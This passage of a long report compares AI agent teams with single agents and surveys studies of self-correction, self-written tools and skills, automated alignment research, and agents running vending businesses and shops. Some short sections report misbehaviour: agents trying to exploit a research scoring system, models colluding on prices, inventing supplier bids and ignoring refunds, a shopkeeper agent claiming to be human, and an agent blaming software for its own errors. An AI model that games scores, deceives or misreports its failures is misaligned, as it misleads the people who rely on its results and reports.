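| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7% | 86.6% | 12% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.5% | 93.6% | 33% |

The team did better in every pair. With 1,266 questions, a gap of one or two points could be luck, so the gains for Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are uncertain on their own. Companies can also try several kinds of team and publish the best result, which would make the benefit look larger than it is.

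Newer single agents have often beaten or nearly matched older teams within months. In July, a single Opus 5 beat the team of Opus 4.8 agents that Anthropic had reported in May. GPT-6 Astra alone scored 91.5%, less than a point behind the team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents from two months earlier. However, no single agent in these lists has matched the Mythos 5 team's 93.3%.

### More ability or more computation

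A team of agents can outperform a single agent because it divides the work well, because each member has a less cluttered context, or because the team reads more text and generates more reasoning in total. Only the first two reasons would suggest that a single agent lacks something that orchestration provides.

Anthropic's first well-known comparison, from June 2025, could not separate these causes. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal research test. This is a relative gain, equivalent to a rise from 40% to 76%, for example. Anthropic also reported that single agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so the multi-agent systems used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents. In a separate analysis of BrowseComp, the number of tokens alone explained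 80% of the variation in performance.

In November 2025, Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 on an internal set of difficult searches. When the model led a team, it could search only through its subagents.

| Lead agent | Subagents | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 74.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.3% |
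| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.5% |

Opus 4.5 did better when it directed Haiku, a weaker model, than when it searched alone. Haiku's skill can't explain the gain, but extra reading could, and so could keeping long web pages out of the lead agent's context. The lead agent's ability also mattered, since it has to divide the question sensibly and reconcile the answers. With the same Sonnet subagents, Opus scored 19 points higher as leader than Sonnet did. Subagents did not make up for the weaker leader, as the all-Sonnet team did worse than Opus alone.

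Anthropic's tests of Opus 5, from July 2026, come closer to an equal budget. They used two kinds of team:

- In a team of equals, five or ten agents all see the question, have the same tools and can message each other. One of them coordinates the work and submits the answer.
- In a team with subagents, the lead agent creates as many helpers as it wants. They see only its instructions, not the original question.

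The teams' advantage over the lone agent did not come from a higher token limit. Each team member could use up to a million tokens, while the lone agent could use ten million. A team of ten therefore had the same total limit as the lone agent, and it scored 3.1 points higher. A team of five had half the lone agent's limit and did at least as well.

But the lone agent probably often stopped well short of its ten-million-token limit, since Anthropic found that costs rose with the number of agents. A fairer test would restart the lone agent until it had used as many tokens as the team, then have it choose its best-supported answer. If it caught up, the team's advantage would be mostly due to extra computation. Even then, the lone agent would have the weakness of stopping when more searching would have helped.

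The team of ten still failed on 6.4% of the questions, compared with 9.5% for the lone agent. If the lone agent's failures had been mostly bad luck, ten agents should have removed nearly all of them, because the answers are easy to check. But each member had a tenth of the lone agent's limit, so a few questions may have needed a longer search than any member could make.

Most of the gain on BrowseComp probably comes from more computation, given the rising costs and how quickly newer single agents catch up. Apart from any difference in ability, teams also work faster. Anthropic estimates, from token counts and tool running times, that five Opus 5 agents finished 5.6 times as fast as one, and ten finished 5.9 times as fast.

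### Dividing the credit among components

A harness may include a planner, subagents, a memory and a checker, all of which affect each other. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the credit for the result among them. Suppose an agent is tested with and without a planner and a checker, and these are its success rates:

| Components | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Planner alone | 0.5 |
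| Checker alone | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.7 |

Adding the planner first raises the rate by 0.3, and adding it after the checker raises the rate by 0.4, so the planner's Shapley value is the average, 0.35. Adding the checker first raises the rate by 0.1, and adding it after the planner raises the rate by 0.2, so its Shapley value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.5, the total gain from adding both.

A simple ablation overstates the combined contribution of the planner and the checker because it counts twice the 0.1 gain that appears only when they work together. Removing the planner from the full system lowers the score by 0.4 and removing the checker lowers it by 0.2. These drops add up to 0.6, but the two components together contributed only 0.5.

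With n components, the value of component i is

value of i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where S is any group of the other components, |S| is its size and v is the success rate. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to LLM agents in a benchmark called CapaBench. It divided an agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection. Either Llama 3 8B, a small model, or the model under test filled each role, which gave 16 combinations to test. Every combination kept all four components, so a high value for planning means that a better model helps in that role, not that an agent needs a separate planner.

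To measure orchestration, a tester would have to leave the roles empty in the baseline, as in the example. The tester should also give every combination the same number of tokens. Otherwise, if a checker doubles the amount of reading, its 0.15 includes the benefit of the extra reading. CapaBench has more than 1,000 tasks, covering shopping, mathematics, theorem proving, operating systems and robots. None of these areas is mainly about retrieval, so its results can't show which components a search agent needs.

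### Training a model to search

Developers can also teach the model what the harness used to do. Du distinguishes three ways of controlling an agent's memory, and the same division works for web search:

- Fixed rules, such as always fetching the five most similar records or summarizing after a set number of turns
- Tools that the model can call when it decides to
- Training that rewards the model for using those tools well

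Only the fixed rules are clearly orchestration. With the other two, the model determines whether to search, even though the harness runs the search.

*DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and colleagues, shows how much training alone can raise accuracy. It used a small model of four billion parameters that could send queries to a search tool and read the results. The model's average accuracy on live-web tests in general search, finance and science was 27.5% before training, 35.4% after reinforcement learning on the live web, and 38.2% after training in simulated search environments that drew on stored documents. Search costs were about $18 for the simulated training, compared with $4,548 for the live-web training.

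The gain of about 11 points from training is larger than any team's gain on BrowseComp, though a weak model has more room to improve. The small model still failed most of the questions after training.

Training and orchestration can also be combined. In September 2026, AREX-2, an open model with 27 billion parameters from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, scored 84.0% on BrowseComp, about the same as Opus 4.8 alone. The academy had trained AREX-2 for research and ran it with a procedure that allowed up to 1,500 turns per question. Steel.dev lists no score for the model without that procedure, so the published result doesn't show how much the training and the procedure each contributed.

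For facts on the open web, the claimed weakness described agents of early 2025 fairly well but no longer describes the best ones. The November 2026 models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are newer than any of the agents in these comparisons.

### Long texts, document collections and tool catalogues

A model that already has the whole text in its context needs no search tool, but it still has to pick out the right passage. OpenAI's MRCR v2 tests this by placing eight nearly identical requests in a long conversation and asking the model to repeat its answer to one of them, for example the third request for a poem about the same animal.

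OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on conversations half that length. Du describes an older finding that models often overlook material in the middle of a long text. OpenAI's results suggest that this problem is now small for the newest models, at least when the question identifies the passage exactly.

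Following connections through a long text is harder. GraphWalks gives the model a huge list of links between points. In one task, the model names every point that links directly to a given one. In the other, it follows links outward over several steps. Agentpedia reports these results from June 2026 on texts of up to a million tokens, scored by F1, a measure that penalizes both missing and wrong items:

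| Task | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Find direct links | 97.5 | 83.3 |
| Follow links over several steps | 79.4 | 68.1 |

Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on the multi-step task when the texts were a quarter as long. So text length still mattered, but mostly when the model had to combine many passages.

Progress has been slower on OfficeQA, in which agents have to find tables in a large collection of old US Treasury bulletins and calculate with the numbers. Opus 5 scored 78.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 77.6%, while on BrowseComp Opus 5 was 6.5 points better. On a harder subset of 133 OfficeQA questions, Opus 5 scored 66.9%. The failures may come from misread numbers or faulty calculations rather than poor searching, but the cause can't be determined from the scores alone.

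Tool catalogues have the same problem. Newer models do much better on MCP Atlas, which tests finding suitable tools as well as using them. Opus 4.5 passed 62.3% of its tasks in November 2025, and Opus 5 passed 85.8% in July 2026. On Toolathlon Verified, which has 108 tasks and more than 600 tools across 32 applications, Opus 5 succeeded in 80.6% of its attempts and solved 73.1% of the tasks in all three attempts. These results show that the agents found the right tools most of the time.

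Neither benchmark tests the same model with and without help in finding tools. The nearest comparison is on Δτ-Bench, where removing irrelevant tools helped an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

### An agent's own records

Searching old records differs from searching the web because the agent or its harness decides what to save. The agent cannot retrieve a fact that was never saved. Du describes memory as a cycle of writing, managing and reading, in which one bad entry can cause mistakes for a long time.

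Repeatedly summarizing an agent's history is one way information can be lost. In Du's example, an agent handles 50 conversations a day, and the harness regularly condenses its history. On the first day, someone tells the agent never to call the production database directly. This rule is in the first summary but may be gone by the third because it came up only once. After that, the agent can break the rule even if it searches its memory perfectly. Du recommends keeping the original records outside the context, where the agent can look them up.

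Such a memory appears to make a large difference when later tasks depend on earlier ones. Du reports that on MemoryArena, a benchmark with tasks spread over several sessions, agents with an active memory completed more than 80% of the tasks, while agents with only a long context completed about 45%. This gap is far larger than any gain from teams on BrowseComp. But the survey dates from March 2026 and does not name the models tested, so its figures are weak evidence about current agents. The newest models are also better at long-context recall, which may have narrowed the gap.

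One result suggests that a current model can use its own earlier work without a special memory. In ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program without seeing its original code. Anthropic ran Opus 5 for five sessions per program, each starting with an empty context and any code from the previous session. Its programs passed 83% of the tests after the first session and 93% after the fifth. Opus 5 must have understood enough of the existing code to continue, but each session also gave it more working time. Code is also an unusually complete record, since the files contain everything needed to continue.

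Developers are moving away from relying on summaries alone. In OpenAI's Codex harness, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes as its context fills up and search its earlier contexts, so it can recover a test result it never wrote down. The harness stores the earlier contexts, but the model has to detect that something is missing and search for it. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include scores for the same model with and without this feature.

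## Before-and-after tests of self-revision

Agents improve their own work fairly reliably when they can check the result, but much less reliably when they have only their own judgment. On logic puzzles with easily checked answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed about three-quarters of its errors and kept all of its correct answers. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, it changed slightly more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

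Self-revision covers three activities that need separate tests:

- correcting an answer without any new information
- correcting work after feedback, such as a failed test
- making a lasting change to one's own notes, tools, workflow or weights

Chojecki's self-revision score counts only lasting changes. An agent could be good at fixing a program after a failed test and still write misleading notes about how it fixed it.

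### Second thoughts without new information

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two, a net loss of 13 correct answers. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

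Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found three faults in those comparisons:

- Some studies used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. Under this rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on a set of common-sense questions. But each question has five options, so learning that an answer is wrong is a large hint. Guessing at random among the remaining options would have raised the score to about 88% after two more tries.
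- Some methods used more computation than the method they were compared with. Three copies of a model that debated each other reached 83.0% after producing nine responses. A simple majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%.
- In one writing task, the instructions for the review described the task better than the original instructions did. When the model had the full instructions from the start, it scored 81.8% at first and 75.1% after revising.

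A model may leave an error alone because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it never looks for it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these causes by planting the same mistake, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. He defined the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

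The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's success rate when an error is its own rather than the user's. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge but did not use it. Tsui points to the models' training data, which contained very few examples of a writer changing course, whereas the data used to train reasoning models contained many.

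Tests that use planted errors probably exaggerate the problem. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

Reasoning models do some of their checking before they give a first answer. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), errors planted in the models' own reasoning lowered success rates by an average of about 62 percentage points. That average excludes the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the only model without a meaningful loss.

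The most useful replication is from June 2026. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on several kinds of task. One was SAT, in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a whole logical formula comes out true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. Another was BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning questions. Their published counts give these shares:

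| Model | SAT: errors fixed | SAT: correct answers spoiled | BBEH multiple choice: errors fixed | BBEH multiple choice: correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 100% | 0% | 25% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 11% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 1% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 20% | 38% |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 12% | 35% |

A strong model has more correct answers to lose when it revises its work. Gemini 3 Pro Preview started at 84% on BBEH. It gained 4 points by fixing a quarter of its errors, but lost 2.9 points by changing 3% of its correct answers to wrong ones. A model that started at 95% and fixed the same share of its errors would have no net gain if it changed 1.3% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

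Stav and colleagues did not compare self-correction with other methods that use the same amount of computation, such as a majority vote, so some of the gains on BBEH may come from extra thinking rather than from finding mistakes. But extra attempts alone would not explain why the models changed so few correct answers to wrong ones on SAT, so the models were probably checking their solutions.

When answers are difficult to check, a model reviewing its own work can find faults that aren't there. Checking a solution to a materials science question, for example, takes nearly as much knowledge as producing it. In *MatSciBench* (2025), five models with reasoning switched off revised their answers to such questions, making 342 worse and 233 better. In 69.6% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, the model had criticized something that was right.

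Models can also revise too readily. In Codenames, a word game in which players give one-word clues, Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result. Epoch AI saw the opposite problem in newer models, which tended to settle for their first attempts at research tasks.

### When a wrong repair passes the check

An agent learns something new from a failed test but may be falsely reassured by a passed one. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this false reassurance occurs when models repair programs after a software update. Some updates break a program without causing an error. For example, after one change to Python, a program that used to print "Priority.HIGH" prints "3".

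The November 2026 study has 73 tasks based on documented changes to Python, Node.js and SQLite. In the main experiment, a model was given the old program, the release note and some test inputs, then built a repair from a menu of code fragments. If the repair failed a visible check, the model was told which checks had failed and could revise the repair once. Chen and colleagues then ran accepted repairs on hidden inputs to test whether they were correct.

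They kept the tasks the same and changed the inputs used in the check:

- Typical inputs are ordinary examples of what the program receives.
- An edge input is one extra case, written from the release note to trigger the documented change.
- The model's own tests are extra inputs that it wrote before starting the repair.

On average, 41.0% of all the wrong repairs that the menus allowed passed the tests on typical inputs. Adding one edge input reduced this to 6.5%. With three inputs written by GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model that saw neither the program nor the hidden inputs, the figure was 7.0%.

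Those figures treat every possible repair alike, whereas a model picks some repairs more often than others. The counts of the repairs that models actually made show how often an accepted one was wrong:

| Model | Typical inputs | Typical inputs and the model's own tests | Typical inputs and one edge input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.8% | 22.8% | 8.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18.2% | 12.6% | 2.2% |
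| Qwen3.6-35B | 12.2% | 7.6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 5.2% | 2.2% | 1.7% |

The models' own tests helped less than the edge input, and none of the resulting reductions in wrong repairs was statistically significant. One reason is that the weaker models wrote few usable tests. Qwen3-8B wrote them for only 30 of the 73 tasks.

The models seem to have caught their own mistakes at least as well as they caught other models'. On the 21 tasks for which every model had written usable tests, a model's tests accepted 16.1% of its own wrong repairs and 18.7% of other models'. This differs from Tsui's result, possibly because the models wrote their tests before they had an answer that could bias the tests.

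A menu makes repair easier, so Chen and colleagues also had three of the models write whole programs. Compared with typical inputs, the edge input lowered the share of accepted programs that were wrong from about 21% to 6% for gpt-oss-20b, from about 30% to 8% for Qwen3.6-35B and from about 9% to 6% for GPT-5.6-luna.

GPT-5.6-luna made few mistakes, but they were harder to catch. Of its wrong programs that ran cleanly, 48% passed the edge-input check, compared with about 11% for the other two models. The 48% figure is rough because it comes from only 23 programs. If this pattern holds for stronger models, a check that works well on weak models may miss many of the errors stronger ones make.

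In this part of the study, the models also stated the expected output for each of their tests and were often wrong. Their tests rejected 65% of the correct programs from gpt-oss-20b, 49% from Qwen3.6-35B and 13% from GPT-5.6-luna. An agent that trusted such tests would have started repairing programs that already worked.

The results depend on the hidden requirements being fair. An automated audit flagged 34 of the 73 sets as questionable, but the edge input still helped when the team left out the disputed tasks. None of the models that wrote repairs or tests was among the leading models of late 2026.

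### Tools that agents write for themselves

A faulty tool can do more damage than a wrong answer because the agent may reuse it. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in sessions of 11 related tasks. Some tasks required an ability that the supplied tools lacked, such as decoding an unfamiliar file format. The agent could write a tool to do this and reuse it in later tasks.

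The researchers kept 222 of these tools and ran each on 10 to 22 inputs that the agent had not seen. Of these tools, 215 (96.8%) failed every test. Tools written by people passed all the tests, so the tests were not impossible. The tests may still have been too strict about format, because a tool that returned the right values in an unexpected layout would have scored zero.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy describe this as a gap between passing in a session and working on new inputs. That only partly fits their main experiment, in which the agents passed about a third of the checked tasks. The checks also covered the answers to tasks rather than the tools, so many tools may never have worked. The gap is clearer in a separate trial with a Claude Sonnet model, where the agent passed 95% of the checked tasks in a session but the tool it had written there failed all 12 held-out inputs.

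The study also included agents that could not create tools. They passed 33.7% of the tasks, while agents that could create tools passed between 28.7% and 35.8%, depending on which of three methods they used. The new tools had no clear benefit, although the experiment was too small to detect differences below about eight percentage points.

### How to measure a lasting change

An agent that scores higher after changing itself may have improved for some other reason, such as a better search service or luckier test runs. Chojecki therefore subtracts the gain of a frozen copy of the agent, a method called difference-in-differences. In his search-index example, the agent's score rises from 0.78 to 0.84 and the frozen copy's rises from 0.78 to 0.80, so 0.04 of the agent's 0.06 gain is attributed to the revision.

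Chojecki then multiplies the gain by an autonomy factor, which is the share of the work of proposing, carrying out and checking the revision that the agent did without people. With a factor of 0.9, the revision contributes 0.036. He adds up these contributions over a period and divides the sum by a target. If the target is 0.10, this revision alone gives a raw self-revision score of 0.36.

The sum has a serious flaw because it counts a revision that makes the agent worse as zero instead of a loss. Suppose an agent makes a change that gains 0.04, reverses it, and does this three times. The three gains contribute 0.108, enough for the maximum score, although the agent has ended where it began. Random variation between test runs could have a similar effect. Measuring the agent once at the start of the period and once at the end would avoid this.

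### Skills that agents write for themselves

Experiments on self-written skills, which are instructions an agent writes and saves, usually run the same agent on the same tasks with and without them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also included skills written by people with experience of the work. These contain general methods for a kind of problem rather than the answer to a particular task. Most of the benchmark's 87 tasks would take a specialist one to four hours.

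| Agent | Pass rate without skills | Change with self-written skills | Change with human-curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | −8.1 points | +18.2 points |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | −11.3 points | +19.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | −11.5 points | +24.8 points |

The results with curated skills show that these agents can use good instructions. In the runs with self-written skills, Li and colleagues found that agents sometimes never opened the skills they had written. Writing them also took effort away from the task, and some contained mistakes stated with confidence.

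But the agents wrote these skills before attempting the task, so they had no results to learn from. The experiment shows that writing down information already in the model doesn't help, but it doesn't test whether an agent can learn from experience.

*FinSkillBench* (2026) found a similar problem in investment tasks. The skills that agents wrote for themselves rarely improved accuracy, and they used additional turns and context. Excluding one model, agents loaded these skills in 97.7% of runs, so failure to load them was not the main cause.

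Other results are more favorable. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), an agent with a system for creating, testing and managing skills reached 85.2% accuracy with skills it had written. Codex and Claude Code reached about 76% and 75% with their own. The MUSE agent used about 499,000 tokens, compared with 922,000 for Codex and 352,000 for Claude Code. Each agent's accuracy score covers only the tasks for which it had produced a skill, and these sets of tasks differed. An agent that wrote skills only for problems it understood well would have an advantage.

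*SkillOS* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write and maintain a library of skills for other models, which were left unchanged. The trained system did better than agents with no memory and agents with other kinds of memory on tasks including web shopping and reasoning. Since the models doing the tasks hadn't changed, the gains must have come from the library. However, Qwen3-8B learned to maintain the library through training that people had set up, not on its own initiative.

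These agents changed their instructions but not their harnesses, the software that runs them. The results therefore don't show whether a coding agent would benefit from editing its own harness.

### Research with a score to improve

The strongest evidence that agents can improve on their earlier attempts comes from their research on other models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

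Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They repeated this cycle:

1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the results so far.
2. It proposes a training method and writes the code.
3. A second model checks the code for banned shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents.

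For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. A method chosen from the top scorers usually helped in open-ended conversations designed to provoke the bad behavior, and the gains carried over to larger models.

The agents also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems the researchers had made proposals for. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do this. At about $4 an hour per agent, running five agents for that long would cost roughly $130 in model fees, not counting the graphics processors. A researcher could spend up to eight hours on an idea, at $150 an hour.

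The comparison favored the agents because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. Each person's first proposal competed with the best of about 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both improved behavior and preserved the model's general abilities, so any valid improvement by the agents would have won. The result is better evidence for the value of repeated testing than for the agents' research judgment.

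The agents depended heavily on the scoring system that people had built. Chen and colleagues chose three to five benchmarks for each problem and combined the gains with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. When the agents worked toward a single benchmark, their methods did not generalize. People also designed the code checks, the tests of general ability and the hidden benchmark.

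By contrast, the agents did not need people to supply ideas. Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction did about as well as 30 that started from a human proposal.

They also removed parts of the harness while the agents worked on sycophancy. Without the shared results, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23.3% for the complete system. Without the survey of earlier research, they closed 20.7%, compared with 29.4%. The team ran each condition only once. The two scores for the complete system differ by 6.1 points, almost as much as the apparent benefit of sharing results, which could therefore be due to chance.

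Monitoring found that agents tried to exploit the scoring in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but agents that tried harder to avoid detection might have succeeded more often.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on a test of good behavior, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise that same score, so 65% probably overstates how well the model would do on a new test. None of these agents changed its own weights, and the work would not count as self-revision on Chojecki's scale.

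Many research questions have no score that an agent can work toward. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes many judgments that are hard to check, so agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers could then wrongly conclude that a new model is safe.

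## Observation of agents in long runs and in use

Agents that run for weeks stay on task much better than they did in early 2025. They still often fail to search their own records, even when they have a tool for it. Most companies restrict their agents to limit errors. In a 2025 survey, about two-thirds of the systems in use took at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

This evidence is closer to ordinary work than the experiments, but it is less controlled. Vending-Bench, a simulated business, runs each model five times under the same rules. The real shops and the AI Village, a long-running project with many agents, each happened once, so nobody knows how a second run would have gone. Surveys depend on what developers report about their own systems. News stories and blog posts rarely include the number of other attempts.

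### A simulated year in business

The company Andon Labs tests agents by having them run businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent has one simulated year to earn as much as it can from a vending machine in San Francisco. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the location, finds suppliers online and orders from them by email. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the harness includes tools for notes and reminders.

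These are some of the average final balances from before the November 2026 models came out:

| Model | Balance after a year | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | ± $1,367 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | ± $1,346 |

When Opus 4.6 was new, its result of $8,000 was higher than those of the latest models from OpenAI and Google, Futurism reported. GPT-6 Astra nearly doubled that within the same year. But progress has been uneven. Opus 5 beat the older Opus 4.7 by only $245, and Opus 4.8, released between them, is not in the top ten. Distill Intelligence, a site that tracks company news, lists Claude Fable 5 as another disappointment.

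Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn $63,000 in the simulated business, a figure that Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* repeats. The estimate was calculated rather than measured by having a person run the business. GPT-6 Astra's balance is about a quarter of that amount. The shortfall probably doesn't come from agents losing track of the job. Andon Labs found that the best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and were good at getting low prices, which is evidence against a general weakness at long tasks.

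The balance is a weaker measure of recovery, because an agent that copes badly when a supplier closes could end the year with the same amount as one that overpays from the start. Profit can also come from cheating. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version in which three models ran rival machines and could email each other. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refunds, so its balance may overstate its skill at business.

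### Real shops

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an earlier trial with real goods, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in partnership with Andon Labs. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

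For the second phase, later in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs switched to newer models, revised the instructions, added tools and put an AI "CEO" named Seymour Cash above the shopkeeper to set goals and approve strategies. The Decoder reports that the shop became profitable and that weeks with negative margins became rare. Orchestration could explain the improvement, but as IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out, the changes were made together, so the newer models may account for most of it.

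Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that another machine did much worse, going bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated its agent into giving away the entire stock. The claimed profile does not include resistance to manipulation, but this ability can determine whether a shop makes money. Journalists and AI researchers are more likely than ordinary customers to try to trick the agent, and to tell others when they succeed.

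These were small businesses. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven vending machines, more than 500 users and just over $14,000 in total sales. In 2026, the company moved on to larger businesses. Lichtenberg (2026) describes this in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* as an evolution into stores and cafes within a year.

The clearest example of a retrieval failure comes from Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna received $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit, and it chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it, and it only gave warnings and arranged extra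 training.

Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and to consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. The policy was still in Luna's records and the search tool worked, but Luna did not look for the policy until it received this instruction, which was a small piece of orchestration.

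Luna also failed to learn from a repeated mistake. It kept mistaking a built-in electrical cover in photos of the shop for a loose coaster and asking a clerk to remove it, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article that Slashdot quotes. A saved note could have prevented the repeated requests. The clerk still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when staff needed time off.

By September, Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. This is weak evidence that Luna managed the shop badly, because new shops often lose money in their first months and nobody gave a human manager the same budget for comparison. Reports of success are also weak evidence. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) appeared soon after an agent named Mona took over a café in Stockholm. Some early customers may have come only because an AI ran it, and high sales do not guarantee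 a profit.

### The AI Village

The AI Village gives agents open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity. Each agent has its own computer with internet access and can post in a group chat. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reviews the project's first nine months, in which 19 models worked on 16 goals. With help from people in the chat, the agents raised about $2,000 and brought 23 people to an event in a park. Later, mostly on their own, they recruited 39 people for an experiment but mistakenly left out a control group.

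Tekofsky calls these events "existence proofs", which show that something can happen but not how often. The Village ran one copy of each model, and each copy's behavior depended on its saved memory and on the other agents.

Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product for sale because it kept clicking in the wrong place, but it attributed the failures to the software. Second Thoughts' *GPT-5*, which called the agents of that time "hopeless" at navigating the world, quotes Gemini's account of a bug that made a "Publish" button unresponsive. Gemini had recorded earlier errors in its memory as system faults, which may have led it to interpret each new misclick the same way.

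The misclicks were failures of web execution, which Aghzal and colleagues also found to be the main problem for small models on live websites. Blaming the software was a failure of self-revision, because Gemini could not correct a mistake it attributed to something else. The episode shows that an agent's own explanation of a failure can be wrong, so observers need the record of its actions.

Later models did better. Tekofsky reports that Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks. Claude Opus 4.5 worked about twice as fast as Claude Sonnet 3.7, completing 15 chess games and 18 exhibits for an online museum, while Sonnet completed 8 of each. These figures don't measure quality. In the chess tournament, the only checkmates came from agents that let Stockfish, a chess program, choose their moves.

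Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports on the project after it had grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day. After 40 actions, an agent has to decide what to save in its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarizes it and works from the summary. This process preserves conclusions better than the doubts attached to them.

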